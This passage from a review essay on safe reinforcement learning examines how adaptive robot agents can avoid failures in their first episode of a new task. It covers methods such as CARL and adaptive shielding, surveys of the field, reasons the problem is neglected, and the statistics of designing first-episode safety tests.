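- A robot hand had to rotate two balls in its palm. CARL with the catastrophe signal dropped the balls less often than the incautious model at all six test sizes.
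- In pole balancing, training used poles from 0.4 to 0.8 long. At lengths of 1.5 and above, nearly all methods failed in every adaptation episode. CARL only delayed the failure.

Running the same trained networks with and without the penalty showed what the caution changed. The cautious car drove more slowly and took a wider turn, while the other clipped the corner. In familiar environments, the caution slightly reduced performance in the driving and pole-balancing tasks.

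In the driving and pole-balancing tasks, the published failure totals include an evaluation before adaptation starts. In the driving task, the cautious version earned higher rewards from that evaluation onward. Few of the other methods come with measurements from before adaptation.

However, CARL is poor at adding caution for variation that has appeared many times in training. In the two-corridor building, all its models learn from the same mixture of buildings, so with enough data they agree on the average crash probability of each corridor. If that is 0.05, every model's prediction is below the threshold of 0.5, and the robot goes in without any penalty. The models disagree mainly where they have little data, so CARL is useful for a car wider than any in training, but not for a kind of building that is a small share of the training data yet appears in it many times.

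Lowering the threshold to fix this can cause other problems. With a threshold of 0.25 in the driving task, the car often did not turn at all, and it sometimes hit other edges of the road that it had not encountered in training.

### Shields that infer hidden properties

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) uses a shield that corrects its model of the environment while the robot moves. The hidden parameters in the experiments are gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction. They change from one episode to the next, and the robot can't observe them directly.

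The shield predicts the next state with a function encoder, a weighted sum of functions $g_1, \ldots, g_k$:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = b_1\, g_1(s_t, a_t) + \cdots + b_k\, g_k(s_t, a_t)$$

The functions are neural networks trained in advance on 1,000 episodes of data and then kept fixed. Only the weights $b_1, \ldots, b_k$ change in a new environment. The program finds the weights that best fit the recent transitions by solving a small least-squares problem. For example, if one function describes the effect of braking and the brakes work half as well as usual, its weight falls by half. The policy also receives the weights as a description of the environment, so it can adapt without further training.

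The shield first checks whether the robot is so far from every hazard that no single action could cause a violation. If so, the policy acts freely. Otherwise the policy proposes several actions, and the shield gives each one a safety score:

$$\text{predicted safety margin} - 2 L\, \Gamma_t$$

Here the predicted safety margin can be the robot's distance to the nearest hazard minus the smallest distance allowed, and $L$ measures how fast this margin can change with position. $\Gamma_t$ is a bound on the prediction error. It counts twice because the predicted positions of both the robot and the hazard may be wrong. If the predicted margin is 0.05, $L$ is 1 and $\Gamma_t$ is 0.03, the score is $-0.01$ and the shield rejects the action. If several actions have positive scores, the shield picks at random from the best of them. If none does, it picks the action with the highest score.

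The error bound comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. With 100 past errors and an accepted failure rate of 2%, the bound is the second largest past error. The usual guarantee requires that the order of the data carries no information, which isn't true of data from a moving robot, so Kwon and colleagues use a version that keeps adjusting the bound.

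If the prediction error exceeds the bound in at most a fraction $\delta$ of steps, they prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most

$$\delta + \bar{\epsilon}\,(1-\delta)$$

where $\bar\epsilon$ is the share of steps at which no action passes the check. With $\delta = 0.02$ and a passing action always available, this allows 20 unsafe steps in every 1,000. If no action passes in 5% of steps, it allows 69.

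The robot has the least protection at the start of a new task, when its model of the environment is least reliable. During the first 100 steps of every episode, the shield collects the errors it needs for its bound and doesn't yet apply the margin. The weights also depend on few transitions at that stage. The theorem doesn't reflect this weakness because it concerns a long-run average, which no fixed number of early steps can change.

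The experiments used two simulated robots, Point and Car, with four tasks each. The hidden parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training, while the tests used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, with more obstacles. The comparison methods received the true hidden parameters, but the shield inferred its own description of them. Kwon and colleagues combined the shield with a training bonus for actions with low expected cost, and report that this combination balanced reward and safety well in all the tasks in the unfamiliar environments.

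The more detailed results are less clear. The table gives the percentage of unsafe steps for RCPO, a method that penalises violations in the reward, both alone and with the shield and the training bonus. The shield chose among 5, 10, 20 or 50 proposed actions.

| Robot and task | RCPO alone | 5 actions | 10 actions | 20 actions | 50 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reach a goal | 2.50 | 2.27 | 2.29 | 1.96 | 2.34 |
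| Point, press a button | 1.69 | 2.43 | 1.98 | 2.19 | 1.58 |
| Point, push an object | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Point, follow a circle | 2.47 | 1.38 | 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.87 |
| Car, reach a goal | 2.23 | 2.12 | 1.84 | 2.51 | 2.65 |
| Car, press a button | 1.89 | 1.86 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 1.52 |
| Car, push an object | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Car, follow a circle | 1.58 | 1.28 | 1.44 | 1.88 | 1.49 |

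The shield reduced violations in seven of the eight tasks with 50 proposed actions, in only two with 20, and in six with 5, even though more proposals should give it a better chance of finding a safe action. Much of this variation may be noise, since there were only three random seeds, but Kwon and colleagues attribute it mainly to large prediction errors, which make the safety scores unreliable. The reduction was larger for PPO with a Lagrangian on Point's circle task, where unsafe steps fell from 13.4% to between 2.0% and 4.3%. But the training bonus alone, at its highest setting, cut them to 2.2%, so the shield may have added little there.

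The shield takes little compute to run. Its full check was needed in 7% to 29% of steps, and in the slowest case it lengthened an episode from 4.7 to 6.5 seconds.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses a stricter kind of inference. The designer proves the shield safe for a model with unknown bounds, for instance on how well the brakes work, and the shield infers these bounds from observations as the agent runs. Each inference uses up part of the fixed probability of failure tolerated for the whole system, typically a value such as one in a million. If too little remains, the shield skips the inference. A verified check and a fallback controller use the bounds the shield has established so far.

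The agent can choose how to use the budget and which observations to combine, but it may not base these choices on the observed values. Otherwise it could select the observations that make the brakes look good. It also may not reuse an observation in a later control cycle.

Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded measurements, lowering the failure probability from 5% to one in a billion at the same precision takes only about six times as many measurements. But the shield's bounds must already be correct for every environment the agent might enter before it makes its first observation. As with a simultaneously feasible policy, the first steps are safe only if the designer's initial assumptions cover the new task.

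### Harm in the first episode and after

The agent can also act on its raw history instead of an explicit belief. SCARED, the method with the same cost budget for every episode, works this way. The history contains at least as much information as the exact belief, but the network has to learn which parts of the history matter.

In the grid with hidden obstacles, the network can read 1,500 past steps, or 50 episodes of 30 steps each. When Moeini and colleagues cut the limit to 150 steps, or five episodes, SCARED did poorly, so the agent evidently uses what it learned many episodes earlier.

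Moeini and colleagues plot cost against the number of episodes in the new task, so the plots show the first episode. As episodes accumulated, SCARED's cost fell and its reward rose in the grid, in a continuous version of it, and in running tasks with new target speeds. Early episodes are therefore the most harmful on average. As in the grid, nearly all episodes stayed within the budget, which ranged from 10 to 50 in the continuous version and from 0 to 5 in the running tasks. The results are curves averaged over many budgets, with no separate failure rate for the first episode.

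The alternatives were less consistent. One imitates the learning histories of a standard safe algorithm. In the grid, its cost fell more slowly than SCARED's, even though it used about four times as many training steps. With a four-legged running robot, its cost rose from episode to episode while its reward fell. Xu and Zhu's method earned higher rewards in the running tasks but did not reduce violations, even though it could update its parameters, and it behaved the same way whatever the budget was. The method is meant to be safe at every step of adaptation, but its guarantee holds only if the prior policy is safe in the new task, which these tests didn't ensure.

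SCARED can control cost in an episode with no earlier history because it also reacts within the episode. With a budget of three collisions, an agent that has hit three obstacles can stay on cells it already knows to be clear for the remaining steps. This requires a budget above zero and a safe place to wait. With a budget of zero in the grid, the agent would also have to avoid the first obstacle, which it can't perceive.

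The first steps of the grid test are also fairly easy, because the agent starts in the centre, where the tests had fewer obstacles than the training did. An agent that had learned to expect danger around its starting point therefore had some time to gather data before it reached most of the obstacles. Training with obstacles at the edge and testing with obstacles around the start would be a harder test of safety before adaptation.

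## Why has safety before adaptation received little attention?

Most experiments on adaptive agents don't report how much harm an agent does before it has any data from its new task. Wen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the safety of meta-RL before adaptation "has not received enough attention". They knew of no meta-RL method that explicitly considered the safety of the prior policy, and found no study of it in three earlier applications of meta-RL to self-driving cars. Five years later, *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* still described safety requirements in meta-RL as underexplored.

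Both papers introduce a method to fill the gap, so their authors had a reason to describe it as large. Wen and colleagues' claim is about the prior policy, while Li and colleagues' is about safety in meta-RL as a whole. Of the three earlier methods Li and colleagues list that add constraints to meta-RL, only Xu and Zhu's limits the cost of the prior policy in every task.

The 2021 claim was also a little too strong. CARL, a method Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, penalised predicted catastrophes from the agent's first step in a new environment, and some of its failure totals included failures from an evaluation before adaptation.

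### What the surveys cover

Surveys are a second way to check whether safety before adaptation has received little attention, but the best-known one, by García and Fernández (2015), can't answer the question because it predates RL² and MAML. A safe prior policy would fit the second of its two categories, which covers methods that change how an agent explores by giving it outside knowledge or a measure of risk.

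Wachi and colleagues define all seven of their constraint formulations for a single CMDP, so none requires a policy to be safe across a family of tasks. They also distinguish safety during training from safety after convergence, and a first episode in a new task doesn't clearly belong to either period.

Kushwaha and colleagues' April 2026 survey has only one sentence on meta-learned safety, which describes a 2020 paper by Grbic and Risi as recent work. None of the survey's five open problems is about first exposure to a new task, although two are closely related.

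Kushwaha and colleagues say that safe reinforcement learning in changing environments has seen little study. They want an agent to detect that its policy has become unsafe and correct it, "ideally without catastrophic failure during the transition". They discuss this problem for systems of several agents, where the group of agents can also change over time.

The other is safety when the agent can't observe the full state. A hidden task is a special case of this, where the hidden part stays the same for the whole episode. Kushwaha and colleagues describe two possible requirements. The first, which they call very strict, is that the constraint holds in every state consistent with the agent's observations. The second is that it holds with high probability given the agent's belief. For an agent with no data about its task, the strict version amounts to requiring a simultaneously feasible policy,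 and the weaker one resembles the requirement in ISDAC. But their examples are a robot with limited sensors and a car that can't see around corners, and they don't connect the problem with new tasks.

The most relevant survey, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), covers agents that keep learning while the environment changes. It discusses PEARL+ and safety before adaptation in one paragraph and includes PEARL+ among the eleven methods in its comparison tables. The tables list PEARL+ as maximising performance within cost constraints, but PEARL+ has no separate cost and includes its penalty for crashes in the reward.

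Tomashevskiy does require an agent to be safe for its whole lifetime, including the time it takes to adjust to a change. He proposes making a limit on that time part of the definition of safety, and knows of no earlier work that uses such a limit. The limit would shorten the dangerous period, but it wouldn't make the first episode safe. In the two-corridor building, the robot that guesses adapts after one episode but crashes in half of its first episodes.

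### Possible explanations

Wen and colleagues blame the training objective. They say most meta-RL research aims at data efficiency and fast adaptation, and PEARL optimises only the return after the agent has inferred something about the task. This explains the lack of attention in work on PEARL and the usual form of MAML, but not in work on RL², which counts reward from the first episode. Li and colleagues also describe the standard meta-RL objective as one that counts reward from the first step.

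Researchers may overlook a failure in the first episode even when they count that episode's reward. Suppose a robot crashes in its first episode, earns nothing, and then earns 10 in each of the next 99. Its total is 990 out of a possible 1,000, so a researcher who compares methods by total reward will see a nearly perfect result.

Another possible explanation is that the usual meta-RL problems have no cost signal from which to count failures. No source here makes this argument, and the evidence for it is mixed. Li and colleagues tested safety by imposing a speed limit on a running robot, and Moeini and colleagues used a grid with hidden obstacles. But Wen and colleagues took their two walking robots from earlier meta-RL papers, and chose them because it was already clear what counted as a failure. On problems like these, researchers could have counted failures without a new benchmark, but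 they did not usually report them.

Research on safe reinforcement learning includes safety costs but usually only one task. Tomashevskiy says that most methods assume a stationary environment, where rewards and transition probabilities don't change. The widely used software libraries also mostly implement limits on cumulative cost in a single CMDP, and Wachi and colleagues say that the easiest way to start is with an algorithm from one of these libraries. Kushwaha and colleagues list the safety signals and example tasks of six common test environments, but not whether an agent meets new tasks at test time. One of the six, SafeLife, generates its levels automatically, so it could supply new tasks without much extra work.

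Researchers have also divided the problem between two fields. Kushwaha and colleagues treat robust reinforcement learning, which deals with uncertainty about the environment, as separate from safe reinforcement learning, which deals with explicit constraints. Safety before adaptation needs both, because the agent has to respect a constraint while it is uncertain about the task. This division probably best explains the neglect, since it accounts for gaps in the methods, the software and the tests.

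Simulators may have made the gap easier to ignore. In most papers, both training and the new task are simulated, so a crash is harmless in either. Researchers would have more reason to study the first episode of a real task, because it would be the first in which a crash mattered. This explanation is also an inference, but it fits the work of As and colleagues well, who measured the first runs of their policies and were working with a real car and a real four-legged robot.

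Training from recorded data can also hide the problem. Wachi and colleagues call such methods inherently safe during training, because the agent never acts in the environment. But this only delays the risk until the finished policy first controls a machine.

Theorists pass over the first episode for a different reason. They often assume it is safe. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, safety guarantees during learning typically need extra assumptions, such as well-behaved dynamics or a safe starting policy. The theorems for OptPess-LP and DOPE assume a safe starting policy, which leaves out most of the difficulty of a new task.

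The question of safety before adaptation arises in only a small part of the field, because most algorithms have no safety guarantee during training. Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms that limit expected cumulative cost while interacting with the environment. Only one, DOPE, has a proof of safety during training.

The problem is also hard. Tomashevskiy says there are few studies of safe continual learning because the subject combines sequential learning, adaptation and constraints. He adds that designers often don't know the constraints of later tasks when they write the specification. For example, a 40 mph speed limit that suits a test road can be dangerously slow on a highway and far too fast off-road. Designers can't train a prior policy to avoid unsafe behavior in the next task if they don't know what will count as unsafe there.

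Finally, researchers who work on the problem may not find each other's work. Tomashevskiy describes the related studies as scattered across meta-learning, predictive control, constrained decision processes and Bayesian exploration. The terms also vary. Wen and colleagues write of pre-adaptive task-robustness, Ni and Kamgarpour of test-time safety, and Xu and Zhu of anytime safety, while work on simulators often uses "zero-shot".

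Even the word "safe" has several meanings. Yash Chandak and colleagues (2020), whose method Tomashevskiy reviews, call a new policy safe if it performs better than the old one, with no separate limit on harm. By that definition, a policy that makes a robot crash 50% of the time could count as safe if the old one made it crash 60% of the time.

### First exposure under other names

Scattered work can also make a topic look more neglected than it is. Control engineers, for example, have long dealt with systems they can't describe exactly. Gu and colleagues contrast the long history of safe control with research on safe reinforcement learning, which they describe as still at an early stage. If that older work already solves the problem, meta-RL researchers have only been slow to use it.

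Robust control is mathematically the closest field to safety before adaptation. The designer specifies a set of models and looks for one policy that works for all of them. If the requirement is a limit on cost, that policy is simultaneously feasible, meaning that it meets the limit in every model. Robust methods therefore cover the safety of the first episode, provided that the new task is in the set.

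But many robust methods maximize worst-case expected reward, which doesn't ensure safety. Suppose the long way round the two-corridor building is worth only 4 instead of 6. A robot that picks a corridor at random earns 5 on average in either kind of building, so its worst-case expected reward is higher than that of a robot that always goes the long way. The policy with the highest worst-case expected reward therefore crashes half the time.

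A robust policy also usually stays fixed, so it has to be safe for the life of the robot, and it isn't expected to prepare the robot for learning. A prior policy has to be safe only until data arrive, and a good one also collects useful data. For example, if the robot can see the corridors from a window, a good prior policy would send it there first, but going there wouldn't help a robust policy without memory.

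Domain randomisation directly concerns first exposure, because the policy has to work in a new environment without adaptation. But its ordinary form limits only the average cost over simulated environments, and this requirement was too weak in SPiDR's hardware tests.

Tests of transfer from simulation to a real robot are the most realistic, because they include the robot's first real run. But they usually cover only one real environment, such as one robot on one laboratory floor, so ten successful runs there are little evidence of how the policy would perform in another building. The tests also don't measure adaptation if the policy stays fixed after transfer.

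Tomashevskiy's survey describes passive adaptation, in which an agent that notices a change stays either in situations it already knows or within a set of states that remain safe despite the change. This can protect the agent before it has learned anything new, but it fails if the change affects everything, as when every floor in a building is wet. Even a slow change can eventually leave no familiar situation to retreat to.

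The other is a shield for partly hidden states, by Steven Carr and colleagues (2023). It tracks the belief support, the set of states that the agent can't yet rule out, and uses it to select safe actions. Tomashevskiy criticises the method because it updates this set only after new observations, which can slow adaptation. That is less of a drawback in the first episode because, if the hidden state includes the task, the set begins with every task the designer considers possible. In the two-corridor building, a shield that requires safety in all of them blocks both corridors from the start and allows the long way. The method requires specifying in advance what to reach and what to avoid. Tomashevskiy counts it as one of only two in his survey with hard guarantees.

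Researchers have studied first exposure to a new task, but mainly for policies that stay fixed or under requirements that don't limit harm in each task. They have paid little attention to how to make an agent safe in its first episode when the same agent is supposed to keep learning.

### What an adequate test would measure

A test of pre-adaptation safety has to report failures in the first episode separately. This episode is often called episode zero because the agent starts it with no data from earlier episodes. If the agent can adapt within an episode, the test should also report the step at which each failure happened, because a crash at step 3 may have a different cause from a crash at step 300.

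The number of episodes depends on the failure rate that the designer will accept. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, this probability must be at most 5% when $p$ is 0.001:

$$0.999^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

About 3,000 episodes without a failure are therefore enough to support the limit that Wen and colleagues set, but they must all be first episodes. An agent that learns over 3,000 episodes in one task has only one first episode, so the tester has to erase the agent's memory and undo any changes to its parameters before every trial.

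A policy can also fail this test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 episodes without a failure. A longer test that tolerates a failure or two gives a good policy a better chance, at the same level of confidence:

| Failures allowed | First episodes needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.02% |
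|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | about 4,700 | 31% | 75% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 39% | 87% |

The tester must choose a row before the test begins. Someone who starts with 3,000 episodes, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,700 has given the policy two chances to pass, so the confidence is no longer 95%.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the number of episodes. Suppose a policy always crashes in 5% of buildings and never in the others. If a tester draws 30 buildings and runs 100 first episodes in each, there is a 21% chance that none of them is dangerous. The tester would then see 3,000 episodes without a crash, although the true crash rate is 5%. To measure the average crash rate over the task distribution, the tester should draw a new task for every episode.

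An average still can't show whether the policy is safe in each task, so the test needs a second part with many episodes per task. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% in all of 30 tasks at once, a simple correction for multiple comparisons requires about 6,400 failure-free episodes per task, or 192,000 in total. At one minute per episode, these would take a real robot 133 days of nonstop operation, compared with 50 hours for 3,000 episodes. A simulator can run them much faster, but the result then depends on how realistic the simulator is.

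A policy's failure rate in its worst task is easy to overestimate. Suppose a policy fails 2% of the time in each of 50 tasks, and the tester runs 30 episodes in each. There is about a two-thirds chance that at least one task will show a failure rate of 10% or more. Reporting the highest observed rate would make the policy look worse than it is. The tester can avoid this by using one set of episodes to find the task that looks worst and a fresh set to measure its failure rate.

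These calculations apply only to the tasks the tester sampled. Tests outside the training distribution should therefore report failures at several distances from it, as Zhang and colleagues did with wider cars and longer poles. A single average would combine results from small changes that the agent handles well with results from large ones that it can't handle.

What changes between tasks also matters. Tomashevskiy classifies changes by whether they affect the transitions, rewards, available actions or constraints. The ISDAC tests changed only the rewards, and a harder test would change the transitions or the constraint. If the constraint changes, as speed limits do from road to road, the tester has to state whether the agent knows the new limit.

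A failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing what was achievable. A robot that never moves can have a perfect safety record, so the test should also report reward, both in the first episode and after adaptation. Some families of tasks have no safe first action, as in the two-button example. In small test problems, a designer can calculate the lowest failure rate that any prior policy could achieve in its worst task. If that rate is 50%, as it is for the buttons, a method that fails 50% of the time has done as well as possible, and the designer needs to give the agent a sensor or a third button.
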